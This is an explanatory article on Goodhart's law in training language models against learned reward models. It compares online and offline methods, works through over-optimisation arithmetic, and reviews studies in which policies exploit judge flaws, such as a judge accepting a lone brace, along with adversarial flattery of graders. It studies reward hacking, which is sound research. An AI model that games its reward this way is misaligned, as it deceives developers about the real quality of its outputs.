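# Goodhart's Law in Online and Offline Training Against a Learned Reward

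## Proxies, reward models and what online and offline mean

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people use it as a target. In machine learning, it describes a common training problem in which a system learns to raise a score that only approximates what its developers want, and past some point the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure gets worse. Most large chatbots have been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which carries this risk. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second neural network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the chatbot then learns to write answers that the second network scores highly.

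*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared systems that train on their own outputs with systems that train on a fixed dataset. Across four public datasets, the systems that trained on their own outputs generally reached higher quality for the same amount of change to the model. This is puzzling because they would seem more likely to exploit a flawed score. A system that writes its own training examples can drift towards whatever the score overrates, while a fixed dataset contains only the mistakes that were in it from the start. Part of the puzzle comes from terminology, since researchers use "online" for at least three different things.

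### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 article on education by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Goodhart's sentence fits machine learning better, because a correlation may hold for a good while under pressure, and training against it brings real improvement until it collapses. The popular version makes it sound as if a target is useless from the start.

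The proxy is the measurable score that training raises in place of the true goal. Over-optimisation occurs when the proxy keeps rising while true quality falls. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model gets better at earning the score even on new prompts, but the score measures the true goal imperfectly. The two problems can overlap in offline training, where the finite dataset itself serves as the proxy, so fitting its quirks too closely is both overfitting and over-optimisation.

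Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. An answer comes top partly because it is good and partly because it happens to be the length that one grader likes.
- Extremal: selection pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Longer answers were better in the training data, where nothing ran past a page, and at five pages the extra length is padding.
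- Causal: proxy and goal go together without the proxy producing the goal. Informative answers tend to be long, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative.
- Adversarial: an agent with goals of its own responds to the metric. A model with some other aim flatters its graders because flattery earns high marks.

The regressional kind is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it is mild. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that if the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed, the expected true gain is the proxy gain multiplied by Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(noise)). With equal variances, half of the apparent improvement is real. If this were the only effect, true quality would never fall as the proxy rises. Gao and colleagues did see it fall, and they attributed the fall mainly to the extremal kind.

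*Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the difference between these two mechanisms to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Regressional error occurs on outputs like those in the data, and extremal error occurs on outputs unlike them. The source of the training outputs therefore matters, because a policy that generates its own can move away from the kinds of outputs the graders judged. Whether this happens, and how fast, is an empirical question.

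Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to exhibit adversarial Goodhart, and cautioned that their results might not hold for models capable of manipulating the proxy.

### From comparisons to a score

Reinforcement learning usually starts with a given reward function, such as one based on winning or losing a game of Go. A request for advice has no such outcome. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision problem whose reward is missing, so developers have to build one from data. The usual substitute is a reward model. This is a language model in which the last layer, which predicts the next word, is replaced with a layer that outputs a single number.

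The data consist of comparisons, because people can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to write down a rule for it. To connect comparisons with scores, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the model predicts that a grader will prefer A with probability

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

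Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Fitting adjusts the network's parameters to make the graders' actual choices as probable as possible. If the model gave A a 73% chance, the loss (minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the grader's choice) is 0.31 if the grader chose A and 1.31 if the grader chose B. The parameters move a little in the first case and much more in the second.

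The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change any prediction, and the zero point is arbitrary. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, shifts the scores so that answers written by its human labellers average zero.

More important for Goodhart's law, the network gives a score to any text, including text unlike anything the graders saw. The fitting procedure does not check the scores for such text.

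A second gap is between what graders choose and what is actually good. Gao and colleagues mention labellers who pick answers that only appear to do what was wanted. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) adds that a single reward model treats all graders as if they agreed, and so favours the larger groups among them. More comparisons of the same kind would not fix either problem. Experiments in this field often avoid the issue by using a stronger model, the gold reward, in place of the true goal. This makes over-optimisation measurable but leaves out human error.

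### Policies, KL divergence and best-of-n

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Given "The color of the sky", the policy might pick "is" and then "blue". Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of a whole answer, so the policy can also be seen as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. The reference policy is the model before optimisation, which has usually had some training on answers that people wrote.

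KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far the policy has moved from there. Draw an output y from the current policy π, compare how probable it is under π with how probable it was under the reference policy π₀, and average the logarithm of the ratio:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of ln(π(y) / π₀(y)), with y drawn from π.

KL divergence is measured in nats and is zero for an unchanged policy. If the policy stops producing outputs that made up half of its original probability, and doubles the probability of every other output, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

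The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n, which involves no training of the policy. A developer draws n outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues compute the divergence from the reference policy as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly with n. It is 0.19 nats for n = 2, about 1.8 for n = 16 and about 5.9 for n = 1,000, and a further sixtyfold increase to n = 60,000, the largest search they tried, raises it only to about 10.

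Many experiments compare methods by the quality each reaches at a given KL divergence. But reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a similar improvement, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimised. A policy can pick up habits of phrasing that increase divergence without affecting the reward model's score, whereas a small, well-aimed change can raise the score with little divergence. Tang and colleagues do compare online and offline training at equal KL. They use the same loss function for both, which helps but doesn't guarantee that the divergence comes from the same kinds of change.

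### What "online" refers to

In the standard recipe, developers collect comparisons once, fit a reward model to them and freeze it. The policy then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation, which keeps each update small) makes the high-scoring answers more probable. This recipe counts as online in *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), and also under the definitions used by Tang and colleagues and in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025). But in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) use much the same recipe as their baseline and call it "offline RLHF". Mukherjee and colleagues also classify it as offline.

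Both uses of "online" and "offline" are valid. Tang and colleagues use the terms to describe where the training outputs come from, while Asghari and colleagues use them to describe where the human judgements come from.

Tang and colleagues cleanly test the effect of who generates the outputs, because their online and offline runs share the prompts, the loss function and the original comparisons. The offline run takes its pairs of answers from the dataset. The online run samples pairs from the current policy, and a preference model trained on the same dataset picks the winner of each pair. The best-known offline method is DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes intermediate, "semi-online" versions of DPO that collect new pairs from the updated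 model at every iteration.

Whether the reward model stays frozen is a separate question. In principle, a person could judge every answer the policy gives. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) presents RLHF as an online problem that developers turn into an offline one because asking people is expensive. In work on refreshed reward models, "online" means that the judging continues during training. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) defines an online algorithm as one that can ask for more preferences during training, and Gao and colleagues use the word for periodic retraining on fresh human feedback. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) describes the offline case as one where "the fitted model does not influence the data in this fixed log."

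How often the reward model is updated varies widely. In the theoretical set-up of *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it can be refitted after every comparison. Asghari and colleagues update theirs after each batch of 64 prompts. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic updated theirs about once a week, each time giving the newest models to the paid workers who supplied the comparisons.

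Training setups also differ in whether the system can affect the people, graders or environment that its data come from. A frozen reward model doesn't change however many answers it scores. A paid grader following written instructions probably doesn't change much either, although the policy determines which answers she sees. Users may change more. Sun and van der Schaar note that OpenAI's enormous user base supplies a continuous stream of preference data, and Lambert lists signals that a developer could draw from such a stream, such as a user asking for the answer again, closing the tab or writing an angry message. But people who talk to a chatbot every day may come to expect its manner. If they get used to flattery and start marking down plain answers, new data will reflect that preference, and retraining the reward model on it won't make the system less flattering.

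Manheim and Garrabrant give an example of this from outside AI. Someone uses an accurate model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, but builds so many in one area that they slow the wind and make the model's predictions wrong.

The three choices can vary separately, and common set-ups combine them as follows.

| Set-up | Who generates the outputs | Reward model | Can the system affect the source of its data? | Usual label |
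|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed dataset | Nobody during the run; the outputs are already in the dataset | None, and the comparisons stay fixed | No | Offline |
| PPO against a frozen reward model | The current policy | Frozen | No | Online or offline, depending on the author |
| Repeated rounds of human feedback | The current policy or a recent version | Refreshed each round | Slightly, through what graders see | Online, or "iterated online" |
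| Training on live user reactions | The deployed policy | Refreshed, or replaced by the reactions themselves | Yes | Online |

From here on, online training means training on outputs that the current policy generates during the run, and offline training means training on a dataset fixed beforehand. PPO against a frozen reward model is therefore online. We note separately when the reward model is updated or when the system can act on its own graders.

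### What "unbounded" means

Warnings about Goodhart's law often concern unbounded optimisation, in which nobody caps the KL divergence, the number of training steps or the n in best-of-n, and optimisation continues for as long as the proxy rises. The proxy's error may also have no upper limit, but either condition can occur without the other.

Suppose a score is never wrong by more than δ on any possible output. Then the highest-scoring output is at most 2δ worse than the truly best one, because at worst its score is δ too high and the best output's score is δ too low. If δ is small, even unbounded optimisation does little harm. But developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy on comparisons like those it trained on, which gives an average over familiar outputs and doesn't limit how large the error can be on unfamiliar ones.

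An error with no upper limit can have a weak or a strong Goodhart effect, depending on how common huge errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the proxy as the goal plus a random error. A normally distributed error can in principle take any size, but it produces only a very weak Goodhart effect because huge errors are so rare. If the error instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are common enough to dominate the top of the ranking, and the goal and the proxy are negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores. Even then, a budget limits how much of that tail the search reaches. For example, best-of-16 stops at 1.8 nats, however large the reward model's worst error is.

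Gao and colleagues also write of an "unbounded loss of utility". This claim about the outcome comes from extrapolating their fitted curves to infinite KL divergence, which no actual run can reach.

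## How optimisation drives the proxy score and the true goal apart

When a proxy score is the true value plus independent noise, selecting for a high score raises the true value, but by less than it raises the score. The formula for this gain has a short proof. Let X be an answer's true value, Z the reward model's error on that answer, and P = X + Z the proxy score. Suppose X and Z are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

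X equals P/2 + (X − Z)/2, whatever the values of X and Z. The covariance between X − Z and X + Z is Var(X) − Var(Z), which is zero here, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. So P carries no information about (X − Z)/2, which averages zero, and

average of X, given P = P/2.

One half is what the general formula used by Gao and colleagues gives for equal variances.

Best-of-1,000 sampling keeps the answer with the highest proxy score P. P has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41, and the highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24. The chosen answer therefore has an expected proxy score of 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6, and an expected true value of about 2.3, at a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats. With an error-free reward model, the expected true value would be about 3.24 at the same divergence, so the noise lowers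 it by a little under one unit.

A longer search increases both the expected proxy score and the expected true value, to about 6.0 and 3.0 respectively at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues prove nearly the same result for errors confined to a narrow range rather than normally distributed. Unless the errors are heavy-tailed, independent noise never makes true quality fall, so a fall means that the error depends on the answer and that selection is favouring answers the proxy systematically scores too high.

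### A rare answer with an inflated score

A reward model can be accurate on common answers and badly wrong on a rare one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a prompt. The untrained policy gives answers A and B 49% of the time each and answer C 2% of the time. The chance that an answer is truly acceptable is 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C.

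The reward model gives 60% of its weight to true acceptability and 40% to a spurious feature that the preference data happened to reward, such as an authoritative tone. A scores 0.2 on this feature, B scores 0.3 and C scores 1.0. The rewards are 0.62 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.64 for C, so C, the worst answer, gets the highest reward by 0.02.

A developer who tested this reward model on the untrained policy's outputs would probably be satisfied with it. On those outputs, the correlation between reward and true acceptability is about 0.88, and the reward model ranks about 92% of pairs of different answers correctly. All of its mistakes involve C, which makes up one answer in fifty.

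Suppose she now trains the policy to maximise average reward minus a KL penalty, which is λ times the KL divergence from the original policy. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/λ), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. A large λ leaves the policy almost unchanged, and a small λ concentrates it on the highest-scoring answer. Gans calculates that true acceptance is close to 0.743 when λ is very large and approaches 0.4 as λ shrinks towards zero. The same formula gives the values in between.

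| Penalty λ | KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy reward | True acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 0.60 | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 3.91 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Until λ is about 0.035, optimisation helps because it mostly moves probability from B to A, and the reward correctly scores A well above B. By then B's share is under 2%, so further gains in reward come mainly from moving probability from A to C. That move gains 0.02 of reward per answer but loses 0.5 of acceptance, so in this example nearly all the harm occurs during the proxy's last small improvement.

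Best-of-n has the same problem. A batch of 1,000 draws almost certainly contains C, and C is selected whenever it appears. The divergence is then ln 50, or 3.9 nats, rather than the 5.9 nats given by the usual formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the formula as an upper bound. It is exact only when no two draws tie for the highest score.

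### A proxy that leaves something out

Gans's reward model counts something it shouldn't. A proxy can also cause harm when everything it counts is valuable, if it omits other valuable things that compete for the same resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes that a person cares about. More of any attribute is better for her, but a constraint limits how much of them she can have at once. She gives a robot a proxy that counts only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps increasing the proxy score for as long as it can.

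Their example is a system that recommends content to users. True utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and screen space. The designers include only advertising revenue and engagement in the proxy, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. As the system optimises the proxy, true utility rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly.

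Suppose no attribute can go below zero, and the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being. The squares add up to 100 and utility is 16. Giving up a small amount of diversity makes room for about seven times as much revenue, so the trade raises both the proxy and utility. When all four attributes reach 5, utility is 20, the most that the constraint allows. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, so it is 10 and can still go up, and the robot continues. It stops with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero. The proxy and utility are then both about 14.1, which leaves utility lower than at the start.

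Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this end point is typical. If the optimisation converges, every attribute outside the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

The lowest possible value may not be very bad, and in the example the loss stops at 14.1. Their main theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for optimisation to be guaranteed to push utility down to any chosen level or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that the feasible states above any given level of utility form a compact set. Roughly, this means that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while utility stays above a fixed level. The condition fails if, for example, utility is the sum of two attributes and that sum can be at most 10. The robot can then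 trade one attribute for the other forever while utility stays at 10. The guaranteed loss requires trades that get worse as they go on, as they do when returns diminish or costs rise.

Gao and colleagues see a resemblance between this model and reward models that fail to depend on relevant features. A reward model that scores thoroughness but not the reader's time would fit well, since longer answers take more time to read. Qualities that don't compete, such as accuracy and politeness, fit less well, because optimising for one might well leave the other intact even if the reward model omits it.

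### Measuring the rise and the fall

Before 2022, researchers had often seen over-optimisation but had not measured it carefully, because plotting it as a curve takes far more human judgements than most of them could afford. Gao and colleagues replaced human judgements with a gold reward from the 6-billion-parameter reward model built for InstructGPT. They had a policy write pairs of answers and recorded the one with the higher gold score as the winner, which gave 100,000 synthetic comparisons. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

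They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning with PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. Only one set of PPO runs used a KL penalty. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

They describe the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence. The noise model suggests why d is a convenient unit. With equal variances, the expected true value under best-of-n is nearly proportional to d, at about 0.92d when n = 16, 0.94d when n = 1,000 and 0.95d when n = 60,000. If noise were the only problem, a plot of gold score against d would be nearly straight. The measured curves bend downwards, and their shape differs between the two methods. In the table, a and b are positive numbers fitted separately for each method and set of reward models, and ln is the natural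 logarithm.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(a − b d) | d(a − b ln d) |
| Distance d at the peak | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | a²/(4b) | b × exp(a/b − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | a/b | exp(a/b) |

Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, which is zero at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b ln d − b, which is zero when ln d = a/b − 1. At this second peak, a − b ln d equals b, so the height is b times d.

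Setting a = 1 and b = 0.3 in the reinforcement learning formula makes the arithmetic easy, though these values are not fitted to any model. The gold score then peaks at about 3.1, where d = exp(2.33), or about 10.3, and the KL divergence is about 106 nats. It falls back to zero at d = exp(3.33), or about 28. Training to twice the distance of the peak loses a little under 40% of the gain, compared with all of it under the best-of-n formula.

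In reinforcement learning, the position of the peak is very sensitive to b. Lowering b from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from d = 10.3 to d = 20.1 and raises its height from 3.1 to 5.0. A developer who used the formula to decide when to stop would need to know b quite precisely.

Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between the proxy's slope and the coefficient *a* to regressional Goodhart (noise), and the coefficient *b* mostly to extremal Goodhart (unfamiliar outputs). They inferred this from the curves and didn't separately test where the reward model's errors were.

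Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted new results well up to n = 60,000. Their reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, which can't be right, but they kept it because the alternatives that fixed this either made worse predictions at larger distances or needed an extra parameter. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

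Individual questions don't follow the average curve. For a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. The gold model therefore rated the pothole answer above "A sponge", which few people would do. The experiment measures how a smaller reward model's scores diverge from a larger one's, and the larger model also makes errors.

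### Reward models, data and policies of different sizes

Larger reward models allow more optimisation before the true score declines. Gao and colleagues trained each proxy on 90,000 comparisons and found that both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, they could use the same value of a for every proxy, and only b fell as the reward model grew. Their interpretation is that larger reward models make smaller errors on unfamiliar outputs.

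More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than that. Past this threshold all of them improved as data was added, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Four passes over the same data did not improve the gold score, whereas one pass over four times as much data improved it substantially. The effect of data on a and b was less regular than the effect of model size, and Gao and colleagues offered no formula for it.

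Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but the two peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. This is surprising, because a larger policy might be expected to find the flaws in a reward model sooner. However, the comparison covers only two sizes, and both policies were far weaker than current chatbots, so it would be risky to conclude that a policy's capability doesn't matter.

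### What a KL penalty changes

A KL penalty is the usual safeguard against over-optimisation. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty in their PPO runs, policies at the same KL divergence from the initial policy had the same gold score, with or without the penalty. The penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, so its effect on the gold score was like that of ending the training early.

The penalty raised the proxy score at any given divergence without raising the gold score, so it widened the gap between the two. A developer watching only the proxy would have thought that the penalty was improving the answers. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. They also note that PPO's own limit on the size of each update seems to lead to less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty does, for reasons they don't know.

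In more recent runs with a penalty, the gold score levelled off where Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Wang and colleagues trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters by reinforcement learning for 600 steps, with a KL penalty throughout. Their gold reward was the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models. With both scores on a common scale, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score by the end of training had no matching gain in gold score, depending on the model families of the policy and the proxy. Yet the gold score had fallen at most 0.1 standard deviations from its peak.

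The noise model does not fully explain this, although with equal variances it also leaves half of the proxy gain unbacked by a gain in the gold score. It implies that the unbacked share stays the same throughout optimisation, but in the run that Wang and colleagues describe in most detail, that share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. The gold score peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, so almost all of the later proxy gain was unbacked.

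Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. This fits the earlier finding that a penalty works like early stopping, since a run that settles near the top of its curve will look flat. Their direct evidence is weaker. In an exploratory run with a penalty a fifth as strong, the gold score fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, against at most 0.007 with penalties two and ten times as strong. These differences are small, and they had only one run at each of the stronger settings. The main runs might also have declined with longer training.

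The penalty experiments avoid the problem of using KL to compare different methods, because they compare runs of the same algorithm. Reinforcement learning uses much more KL than best-of-n because each training step starts from where the last one ended. Without a penalty, its KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, while the KL of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score rather than against KL. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the two scores at the start, but later reached a higher peak gold score.

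### How much divergence a dataset can support

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study how far a policy should move from the reference policy when its reward model was trained on M comparisons, and give a formula for the effect of data.

In their model there is a large pool of possible answers, and the true values of the answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The policy begins with no knowledge of which answers are good. It then learns the results of M comparisons and may move by at most K nats. Aouad and colleagues prove that its average gain in true value can't exceed

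σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The first term inside the minimum reflects how far the policy moves. A policy that moves by K nats can gain at most σ√(2K), even with access to every answer's true value. At 5.9 nats this limit is 3.44σ, and best-of-1,000 with an error-free reward model comes close, at 3.24σ. The second term reflects how much information the comparisons provide. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about the remaining answers, so the expected value of each is just the average. At best the policy picks the top answer out of about 2pM, and the expected value of the best of that many normal draws is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

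The data can support more optimisation until K reaches ln(1 + 2pM), after which further movement can't increase the guaranteed gain. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow in line with ln(pM). They also construct datasets and policies that come within a constant factor of the limit, so it can't be lowered by more than that factor. The same limit holds when the comparisons are noisy.

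The limit on useful divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so extra data raises it slowly. With M = 300,000 and p = 1%, the limit is about 8.7 nats and the maximum gain is about 4.2σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit by 2.3 nats and the maximum gain by about 12%.

The theorem limits the gain but doesn't show that true quality falls when a policy goes past the limit. The proxy in Aouad and colleagues' construction scores each answer at its expected true value given the comparisons, so an answer that nobody compared gets the average score. Optimising that proxy never produces a gap between average proxy reward and average true reward, however large K is. True quality falls only if the reward model gives unfamiliar answers high scores without evidence, and ordinary training doesn't prevent this.

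To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy and noiseless comparisons, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for a curve based on √M and 57% for a straight line in M.

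A curve based on ln M fitted nearly as well, at 99.0%, and the statistical test couldn't distinguish it from √(ln M) for the smallest proxy. With noiseless comparisons, √(ln M) fitted the two larger proxies better. The experiment supports slow, roughly logarithmic growth more strongly than it supports the exact formula.

Aouad and colleagues kept 300 comparisons for every prompt and increased M by adding prompts, so their smallest dataset covered only two prompts and their largest covered 1,000. The improvement from more data may therefore come from a wider range of prompts as much as from more comparisons.

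None of these tests involved training a policy. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a reweighting of 8,192 sampled answers that imitates the ideal result of training with a KL penalty. Both methods choose among outputs that the reference policy already produces. A budget of 8.7 nats may be sensible for best-of-n, but PPO uses up KL much faster. A developer who imposed the same budget on PPO could end the run well before the data's limit had any effect.

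## Online training against a frozen reward model

Online training updates the policy, whereas best-of-n selects among the outputs of a fixed one. As the policy changes, so does the distribution of its outputs, but the reward model's parameters stay the same. Over a long run, the policy can end up producing mostly text of a kind that no grader ever judged.

### One turn of the loop

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes the training of the reasoning models R1-Zero and R1, gives the settings of a large online run. The algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a simpler relative of PPO. Each training step uses 32 questions and 16 outputs per question, or 512 outputs in all. A grader scores every output, and GRPO compares each score with the others for the same question:

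advantage = (score − average score in the group) / standard deviation of scores in the group.

Each update makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and outputs with a negative advantage less probable. The updated policy then generates the next outputs. To save time, DeepSeek generated 8,192 outputs at once and divided them among 16 training steps, so some came from a slightly older version of the policy than the one being updated. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, using about 5.3 million outputs.

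If one output in a group of 16 scores 1 and the others score 0, its advantage is about 3.9. If 15 of the 16 score 1, each has an advantage of about 0.26. A high reward therefore has more effect when it is rare, whether or not the output deserved it.

In an idealised version of the loop, each step multiplies an output's probability by exp(η × reward), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After t steps, the policy is the best one under a KL penalty with λ = 1/(ηt), so a run without a penalty passes through the same policies a developer would get by gradually lowering λ. In Gans's three-answer example, true acceptance would therefore rise and then fall within a single run, even though the reward model stays fixed.

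High judge accuracy before training gives little protection against exploitation. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small policy on maths problems, using a second language model as a frozen judge of whether each answer matched the correct one. On the policy's ordinary answers, the six judges they measured had balanced accuracies (the average of their accuracies on right and wrong answers) of 93% to 99%. But one of the more accurate judges accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer on 63% of problems. On hard problems, all three training runs against this judge ended in exploitation, compared with one of three against the less accurate model it was built from.

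### A flaw in one output in 10,000

Suppose a reward model gives its top score to a useless type of output that makes up one in 10,000 of the reference policy's outputs. If a developer collects 1,000 outputs for people to judge, the chance that none is of this type is 0.9999^1,000, or about 0.90, so the data will probably contain no evidence that the top score is wrong. With 10,000 outputs, the chance is still about 0.37.

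She then trains online for 1,000 steps of 512 outputs each. If training didn't change how often the flaw appears, the policy would still produce it about 51 times in 512,000 outputs, or roughly once every 20 steps. But each time the flaw appears, it receives the top score, and the update makes it more likely to appear again.

| Share of outputs with the flaw | Flawed outputs per step | KL divergence (nats) |
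|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 5 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 51 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 256 | 3.9 |
| 100% | 512 | 9.2 |

The divergences assume that training changes only how often the flaw appears. In the idealised loop, the odds of the flaw grow by a constant factor per step as long as its reward advantage stays the same, so moving from one row to the next takes about the same number of steps, down to the 50% row. Half of the steps needed to reach 50% pass before the flaw makes up 1% of outputs. A developer who read 50 outputs at that point would have a 60% chance of missing the flaw.

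Putting all the probability on the flaw produces a KL divergence of ln(10,000), or about 9.2 nats. Reinforcement learning typically produces a much larger divergence, so a KL limit would have to be quite tight to prevent this outcome.

The example's weakest assumption is that 51 appearances are enough to start the growth. In a real network, the update from one flawed output is mixed with the updates from hundreds of others. Lyu and colleagues started with a policy very like the one in the example. Before training, 19 of its 174,760 outputs, or about one in 9,200, belonged to any of 14 known families of flaws. Their control runs, which used a policy with no added flaws, showed no exploitation in 300 steps. In a separate run against a judge known to be exploitable, the policy produced only 5 flawed outputs out of 76,800, and again no exploitation developed.

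Lyu and colleagues had to fine-tune the policy on examples of the flaws before they could get it to exploit them. They counted a flaw as exploited once its rate on test problems had risen by five percentage points and stayed there for two checks. By then, the policy had produced between 234 and 804 rewarded outputs with each exploited flaw. This suggests that 51 such outputs would be too few, but a run as long as R1-Zero's would produce the same flaw about 530 times even without reinforcement. The comparison is rough because the number needed probably depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the policy. Still, a flaw that has no effect in a short run could come to dominate the outputs of a run ten times as long.

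### Dearnaley's argument about learners and raters

Roger Dearnaley's post *The Best Way to Align an LLM* (2025) gives a general argument that online training is more exposed to Goodhart's law than offline training. He makes it in support of a proposal to align models through curated training text, but it doesn't depend on the proposal. It has three premises:

- Reinforcement learning is a contest between a learner and a rater. The learner will almost certainly exploit any flaw that earns it a better rating than it deserves, unless exploiting the flaw is harder than doing the task properly.
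- In online training, the learner controls which episodes (complete attempts at a task) the rater has to judge. It can find flaws anywhere, so the rater has to be accurate everywhere.
- In offline training, the episodes come from a source that the learner doesn't control. It can exploit only the errors in the ratings of those episodes, so the rater has to be accurate only across the dataset.

Dearnaley concludes that both kinds of training are dangerous and that online training is worse. In the comments he adds that an online rater has to work quickly and without human help, which is hard to dispute when a run needs 512 ratings per step.

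The idea of a contest is the most doubtful part. One commenter objects that reinforcement learning only strengthens behaviour the model has already sampled. The model doesn't see the reward, and by default it doesn't plan how to get more of it, although a capable enough model might learn to. Dearnaley replies that this wouldn't make the method safe, because a model trained on human text already has plenty of bad behaviour for training to strengthen.

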